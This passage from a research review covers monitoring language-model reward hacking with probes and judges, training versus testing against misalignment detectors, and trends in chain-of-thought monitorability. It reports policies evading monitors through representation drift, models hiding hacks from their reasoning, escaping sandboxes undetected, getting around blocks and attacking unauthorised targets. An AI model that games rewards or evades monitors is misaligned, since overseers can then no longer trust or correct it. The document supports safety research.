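|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task, same seeds | 3 | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained on the task, new seeds | 7 | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on unrelated data | 10 | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

The new probe suppressed hacking on both old and new seeds, but on the new seeds the representations shifted about as much as they had against the probe trained on unrelated data. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems, so a fairly small change to the run brought the shift back. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must be extremely specific to a run to prevent evasion completely, which they consider too expensive for most real training.

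Three runs is a small sample. Because the probe was trained on policies that had never faced a monitor, it had no examples of shifted representations. A full alternation would collect activations from the seven new runs, retrain the probe on them and continue. Wong and colleagues did not do this, so their experiment doesn't show whether the drift would shrink, cycle or keep moving to new places.

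The drift matters even when the policy behaves well. In one run, the policy never hacked, but a probe with a low threshold at first wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers. During training, the flags fell almost to zero and the drift reached −0.2. The probe had become much more accurate on the policy's own answers, but when Wong and colleagues tested it on known hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%.

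If the policy had found the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of its hacks. The training curves of this run did not reveal this weakness, because they showed no hacks and fewer and fewer alarms. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend tracking drift during training, whatever the outputs look like.

### Judges that took no part in training

Four language models, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, served as judges with the same instructions. On a fixed set of answers, Qwen3 235B was right 85.7% of the time and GLM 5.1 85.2%, but GLM 5.1 was the better monitor during training. Policies trained under it solved 19.4% of problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy as the policy adapted. Letting the judge reason before giving its rating helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

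Wong and colleagues then took three runs monitored by Qwen3 235B and had the other judges rate the same answers.

| Judge | Role in these runs | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Gave the penalties | −43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | None | −30% | −48% to −12% |

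Most of the loss carried over to judges that the policy had never trained against. A developer who held one of them back as an independent check would have found it much weaker than expected. The intervals are wide, and Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better instructions might have held up. The shared instructions could also have caused all four judges to miss some of the same things.

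### How far the monitor dominates the reward

A light penalty may not stop hacking, and a heavy one may teach the policy to satisfy the monitor instead of doing the task. Wong and colleagues measure the strength of the monitor's influence as

monitor reward dominance = average of |monitor penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|),

taken over the first 20 steps, before any hacking emerges. If 5% of answers receive a penalty of 3, and the other rewards average 1.1, the dominance is about 0.14.

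The researchers varied the penalty in three ways. They set it at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer. They lowered the monitor's threshold so that it fired more often. They also compared a fixed penalty, applied when the monitor's score exceeded the threshold, with a penalty proportional to the score, which reduces the reward for almost every answer at least slightly.

Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). In the runs with probes, it was also associated with more negative drift, but that correlation was only −0.24, so dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift. The trade-off is therefore weak, and some settings will do much better than others at the same dominance. Dominance was a less useful measure for judges because it never rose above 0.15.

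When the penalties were light or rare, the policy could keep hacking without evading the monitor, despite an occasional penalty. With a graded probe penalty at double weight, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning that the policy almost stopped giving correct answers. Honest attempts were penalised so often that a useless answer the probe didn't flag could get a higher reward. The average drift in the collapsed probe runs was −0.62, about twice as large as in the runs above. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures of the monitor even though no hacking occurred. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, two of them under a different reward scheme.

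### Dropping flagged answers

Training can leave out a flagged answer instead of penalising it, which Wong and colleagues call screening. The flagged answer is then excluded from the group's average and affects the policy update only through the KL penalty. With probes, screening eliminated the drift.

Penalising flagged answers and screening them out might have different effects. Suppose a group of 16 answers are all honest but wrong, and the probe wrongly flags four of them. With a penalty of 3, the flagged answers receive a reward of −2.5 and the others 0.5, which puts the flagged answers 1.7 standard deviations below the average and the others 0.6 above it. The penalty is the only source of difference within this group, so the policy learns only to avoid being flagged. A smaller penalty does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. With screening, the 12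 remaining answers all receive 0.5, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Screening doesn't stop the policy from learning hacks that the monitor misses, though. A missed hack still earns 3.5 and stands out from a group of failed attempts. Some runs screened by probes ended in hacking through semantic evasion. Screening with judges brought no benefit, perhaps for the same reason.

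When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every hack from training, hacking still emerged in 4 of 10 seeds. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and passed its own version without solving the problem. Answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward. Failed attempts at hacking also stayed in, but earned little. Training could therefore reinforce replacing the tests without including any successful hacks. Dropping hacks does not train the policy against them, whereas a penalty would have made both hacking and replacing the tests less likely.

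Part of the problem is how to define a hack. A monitor that fires on anything resembling a hack also removes failed attempts, which is one reason Wong and colleagues combine screening with a low threshold.

### Which redesigned monitors worked

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds and replaced some of the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also used the probes for screening instead of penalties, and used more capable judges. The table shows how the rate of hacking changed compared with training without a monitor.

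| Task and monitor | Original monitor | Redesigned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both redesigned medical monitors reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it.

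The medical probe was not accurate. On a test set, lowering its threshold raised the share of hacks it caught from 18% to 75%, but it also raised the share of other answers it flagged from 10% to 48%, and accuracy fell from 62% to 61%. Many false alarms are acceptable in screening because dropping an answer only loses some training data. The thresholds for these two tasks came from test data that included known hacks, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

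In the biography task, the judge stopped the policy from padding its text with invented facts, but the biographies were still less accurate than those produced without the loophole. The share of claims that a checker could confirm was 23% before training, 11% after training without a monitor, 32% with the redesigned judge, and 49% without the loophole. The biography probe failed mainly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, less than half its rate on its own training data. Screening and easier prompts made its results slightly worse.

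These results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and from loopholes that the researchers defined in advance. Hacks in real training are likely to be more varied and harder to label, and a larger model might adapt to a monitor in ways that Qwen3-4B can't.

### Harder to monitor without any pressure

Models could also become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to penalties. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For current models, much of that evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

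OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training, as measured by lower perplexity, were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

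If lower perplexity makes a model's chain of thought harder to monitor, ordinary progress is enough to weaken the monitor, because initial training mainly aims to lower perplexity and involves no monitor. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their own models.

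AISI has found similar trends in its tests of new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures. Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

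AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for a model that AISI identifies only as DERWENT and below 15% for earlier models. But Claude Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of trials, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all trials. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

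These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it in normal use. They also don't separate the possible causes, because newer models differ from older ones in initial training, architecture and reinforcement learning, and outsiders rarely know whether a monitor influenced the reward. OpenAI's safety document for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Either explanation could account for this decline.

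Google has published something closer to a controlled comparison. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that exposed the policy's reasoning to the reward. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

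So both explanations have good evidence, and they can operate in the same model. There are also cases in between. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including reasoning that accidentally reaches the grader and pressure on the final answers that spreads to the reasoning because one model writes both, and it adds a badly specified reward as another. Wong and colleagues' results don't help decide between these, since their policy wrote no reasoning.

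The cause matters to developers who plan to keep retraining a monitor. If the problem is pressure from the reward, hiding the reasoning from the reward removes much of it, as in Google's second run. If the model has become able to solve the task without writing its reasoning down, retraining a monitor that reads text will not help, because the reasoning is not in the text. Developers would then need a detector that reads activations or actions, and the policy may adapt to that one too if its verdicts affect the reward.

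## Training on a detector compared with testing by one

Developers often audit a language model, retrain it, and then audit it again. If the retraining rewards the model for passing the audit, this is the same game between policy and detector. A developer can instead use the detector only to test finished models, accepting those that pass and discarding the rest. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (mattmacdermott, 2025) argues that this is much safer than training on the detector, even though both methods favour models that pass.

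### The selection argument

Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a bad model, and that a detector flags 90% of bad models and 5% of good ones. Then 1,000 runs produce 200 bad models, of which 20 pass, and 800 good models, of which 760 pass. So 20 of the 780 models that pass are bad, or about 2.6%.

Suppose the developer discards every model that fails and keeps starting new, independent runs until a model passes. The figure stays at 2.6% however many retries this takes, because the accepted model is a random draw from the models that pass. On average, the developer needs about 1.3 runs.

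Now suppose the developer trains each model against the detector instead. If bad models learn to evade it, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is good. When the detector catches only half of the bad models, about 12% of the models that pass are bad. When it flags bad and good models equally often, a pass provides no evidence, and 20% of the models that pass are bad, the same share as before testing.

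mattmacdermott compares this to giving a prize to a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence will probably find one. Putting the sentence and the prize on a poster will not, because anyone can look up the translation.

The argument has four premises:

1. The detector is reasonably accurate on models trained without it.
2. Runs are independent, and the developer can afford to discard some.
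3. Training against the detector mostly hides faults instead of removing them.
4. The detector stays as accurate on later models as it was on the first.

### How accurate the test has to be

The result depends heavily on the share of bad models that the detector catches. If it catches 70% instead of 90%, the share of bad models among those that pass rises from 2.6% to 7.3%. A developer can measure the catch rate on models with planted faults, but faults that arise by themselves may be harder to find.

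mattmacdermott concedes that testing achieves little when good models are rare and the detector is weak. If only 1% of models are good, and a good model is just twice as likely to pass as a bad one, a model that passes still has only a 2% chance of being good.

Adding a second detector can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the one in the example and its errors are independent of the first's, only about 0.3% of the models that pass both are bad. If both detectors make the same errors, the figure stays at 2.6%.

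### When every run shares the same fault

The least realistic premise is that successive runs are independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to mattmacdermott, points out that successive runs may differ in only a few settings, and that even very different ideas come from the same research community. A failure is therefore evidence that the next run will be bad too.

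In the extreme case, a training method produces either only good models or only bad ones. Suppose the developer's method has a 20% chance of being bad, and the detector's errors still vary from run to run. If the first model passes, the chance that it is bad is 2.6%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is bad is 32%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance that the third is bad is 90%.

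A developer who keeps retrying will eventually get a pass even with a bad method, so the overall chance of accepting a bad model is 20% and testing has achieved nothing. To avoid this, the developer has to treat failures as evidence against the method and limit the number of retries. The reply recommends using a good detector mainly to identify which training ideas to abandon, rather than rerunning them until something passes.

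### Whether training removes the fault or hides it

The reply also disputes the claim that training on a detector is always worse. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is good = [P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)] × odds before the test.

In the example, the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 and the odds before the test are 4 to 1, so the odds after a pass are 38 to 1. Training on the detector usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the odds before the test by producing more good models. If the ratio falls to 3, training does better than testing only if it cuts the share of bad models from 20% to below 7.3%. If the ratio falls to 1, the share has to drop below 2.6%.

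Suppose training repairs some of the bad models that the detector flags and teaches the rest to evade it, and every model ends up passing. To match testing with independent retries, training has to repair about 97% of the flagged bad models.

| How the developer uses the detector | Accepted models that are bad |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% |
| Discard failures, with independent runs | 2.6% |
| Discard failures, with all runs good or all bad | 20% |
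| Train until every model passes, repairing half of the flagged bad models | 11% |
| Train until every model passes, repairing none | 20% |

mattmacdermott assumes that a bad model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a bad model that passes, so a small change is enough to hide the fault. The reply answers that closeness alone doesn't determine what training will do, because the rest of the objective matters too. If the main objective already favours bad models that fail over bad models that pass by 10 units, an extra reward of 1 unit for passing will change little. If it is indifferent between them, the same reward could push a model from detectable to undetectable misbehaviour.

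The experiments in earlier sections suggest that hiding is a real danger, but they don't give a general repair rate. Language models may also behave differently in different contexts. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model that can recognise alignment training may learn to respect safety rules there and still break them on other tasks. Its pass rate would then improve without much change in its behaviour on those tasks. Baum also argues that improving the monitor helps but leads to a cat-and-mouse game, in which more training can make a model less safe.

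### How a held-out test wears out

After a failed audit, developers usually change something before the next run, so the verdict influences the next model even if the detector never contributes to the reward. Statisticians face the same problem with a holdout, data set aside to check their results.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 held-out examples with random yes-or-no labels, so no rule's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The analyst tests 100 random rules on them, reverses each rule that scores below 50%, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined rule scores about 60% on the same 1,000 examples, but would score 50% on new ones. With 500 rules, the score on the original examples rises to about 71%. The false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of rules and n is the number of examples.

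The analyst's mistake was to let earlier scores determine the final rule. If the analyst had written down 500 rules before seeing any scores, there would be a 95% chance that all 500 scores were within about 7 points of their true values.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a holdout can stay reliable through much more repeated use if each use reveals less information about it. Their method, the reusable holdout, compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that. If they disagree, the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single example can affect the answers, which makes it hard to tailor later questions to the examples in the holdout.

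The next table shows how many held-out examples are needed to answer k questions with an error of at most τ, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| How the analyst asks questions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| All chosen in advance | log k / τ² |
| Each chosen after seeing exact answers to the earlier ones | k / τ² |
| Each chosen after seeing noisy answers to the earlier ones | √k / τ² |
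| Reusable holdout that detects overfitting B times | √B · log k / τ² |

So a reusable holdout can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

The same reasoning shows why a pass-or-fail verdict alone does little damage. If the developer stops at the first pass, the only possible history is a series of failures followed by a pass, so the developer could have listed all the changes in advance. A report showing which of 20 tests a model failed reveals much more, because it has about a million possible results and the developer can tailor the next change to each.

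However, the theory assumes that the score on each example is correct and that the only error comes from having too few examples. A detector can also give the model wrong scores, and a policy that exploits these errors will pass no matter how many scenarios of the same kind are tested. Adding noise to the verdicts doesn't fix this either.

The theory also assumes that the data can't react to the test, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, developers can treat the test much like one the model saw in training. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo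 concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

Finally, a test can become less reliable even if nobody acts on its results. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model against a monitor that sees only its outputs can still make its reasoning look safer than it is. A reasoning monitor could be affected this way even if it was kept entirely out of training. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

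The obvious remedy is to keep making new tests, such as the newly trained attackers in the Go experiments. OpenAI likewise built two of its tests for Astra after training had finished, and used them to compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a second model blocked an unsafe command, and Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of trials while Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle was a warning or an access error, which Sol tried to get around in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also tested resistance to harmful requests using attackers that had supplied no training data.

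In a third test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other tasks but says it had not built training tasks to target this test. AISI then created its own simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Its perfect score on OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's, which posed a closely related problem. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions.

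### The case for training on the detector

Keeping a detector out of training also has drawbacks. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* argues that leaving known misbehaviour in a model may be unsafe and teaches developers little more. It proposes weighing the chance that training will generalise to better behaviour against the risk that it will select for better-hidden deception.

Whether to train on a detector or test with it depends heavily on how many runs a developer can afford. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* imagines runs that cost $10 billion each, of which a company might discard only a few. If the company can afford one run and will release the model regardless of the test result, testing doesn't help, and the chance of releasing a bad model is 20%. Training on the detector would lower this to 11% if it repaired half of the flagged bad models, but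 the company could no longer use that detector to check the model. If the company were willing to release nothing after a failed test, testing would again be the safer choice.

The timing of the training may also matter. The reply suggests that a weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so training on a detector early could shape the model's values before it can evade the test. The same training later might only teach it to fake good behaviour. This is plausible, but the reply includes no experiment to support it.

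It also warns that some detectors make bad training targets at any stage. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes may favour a dishonest model that never confesses over a mostly good one that admits its errors.

A developer also has options between discarding a model and rewarding it for passing. One is to find the cause of a flagged behaviour, such as a loophole in a task's reward, and fix it. Another is to drop flagged answers from training, although this still selects for what the detector misses. A developer with several detectors can train on some and hold out the rest. This works only if the held-out detectors have different blind spots from the others, and in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges not used in training lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost.

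### What developers keep out of training

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi, 2025) gives the strictest rule, which is that developers should never train on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, because doing so teaches the model to defeat it. Developers have mostly applied this idea to the chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on a model's reasoning. It had found that penalising "bad thoughts" could improve performance in the short run but did not stop most misbehaviour, and could lead a model to hide its intent.

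Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its safety document for Claude Opus 4.5 on December 5, stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. But its models before and after Opus 4.5 did not all follow this practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three lapses that Anthropic had disclosed:

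| Models | What exposed the reasoning to the training signal | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error | About 8% of training episodes |

Redwood, an AI safety research group, relies on Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) for its account of Opus 4. Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the largest lapse. If 8% of episodes are affected, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least one. If only one in 10,000 is affected, the chance is about 1%. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic check that changes the reasoning in a sample, leaves everything else the same, and tests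 whether the reward changes.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to look for cases where reasoning had been exposed to graders, and found that it had made this error too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, several recent OpenAI models were trained partly with graders that could see their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples.

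OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure.

Redwood mostly agrees and says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But the evidence can't rule out a small, targeted effect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader gave it a lower score only in those cases. Those cases would make up about 1 in 67,000 of all samples, too few to show up in OpenAI's comparisons. Over a very large training run, the lower scores might still teach the model not to mention such goals.

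Developers may also lose monitorability even when they keep the reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became better at controlling what it writes there during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Redwood thinks that training on the outputs of earlier models, and pressure on final answers that spreads to the reasoning, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that OpenAI found.
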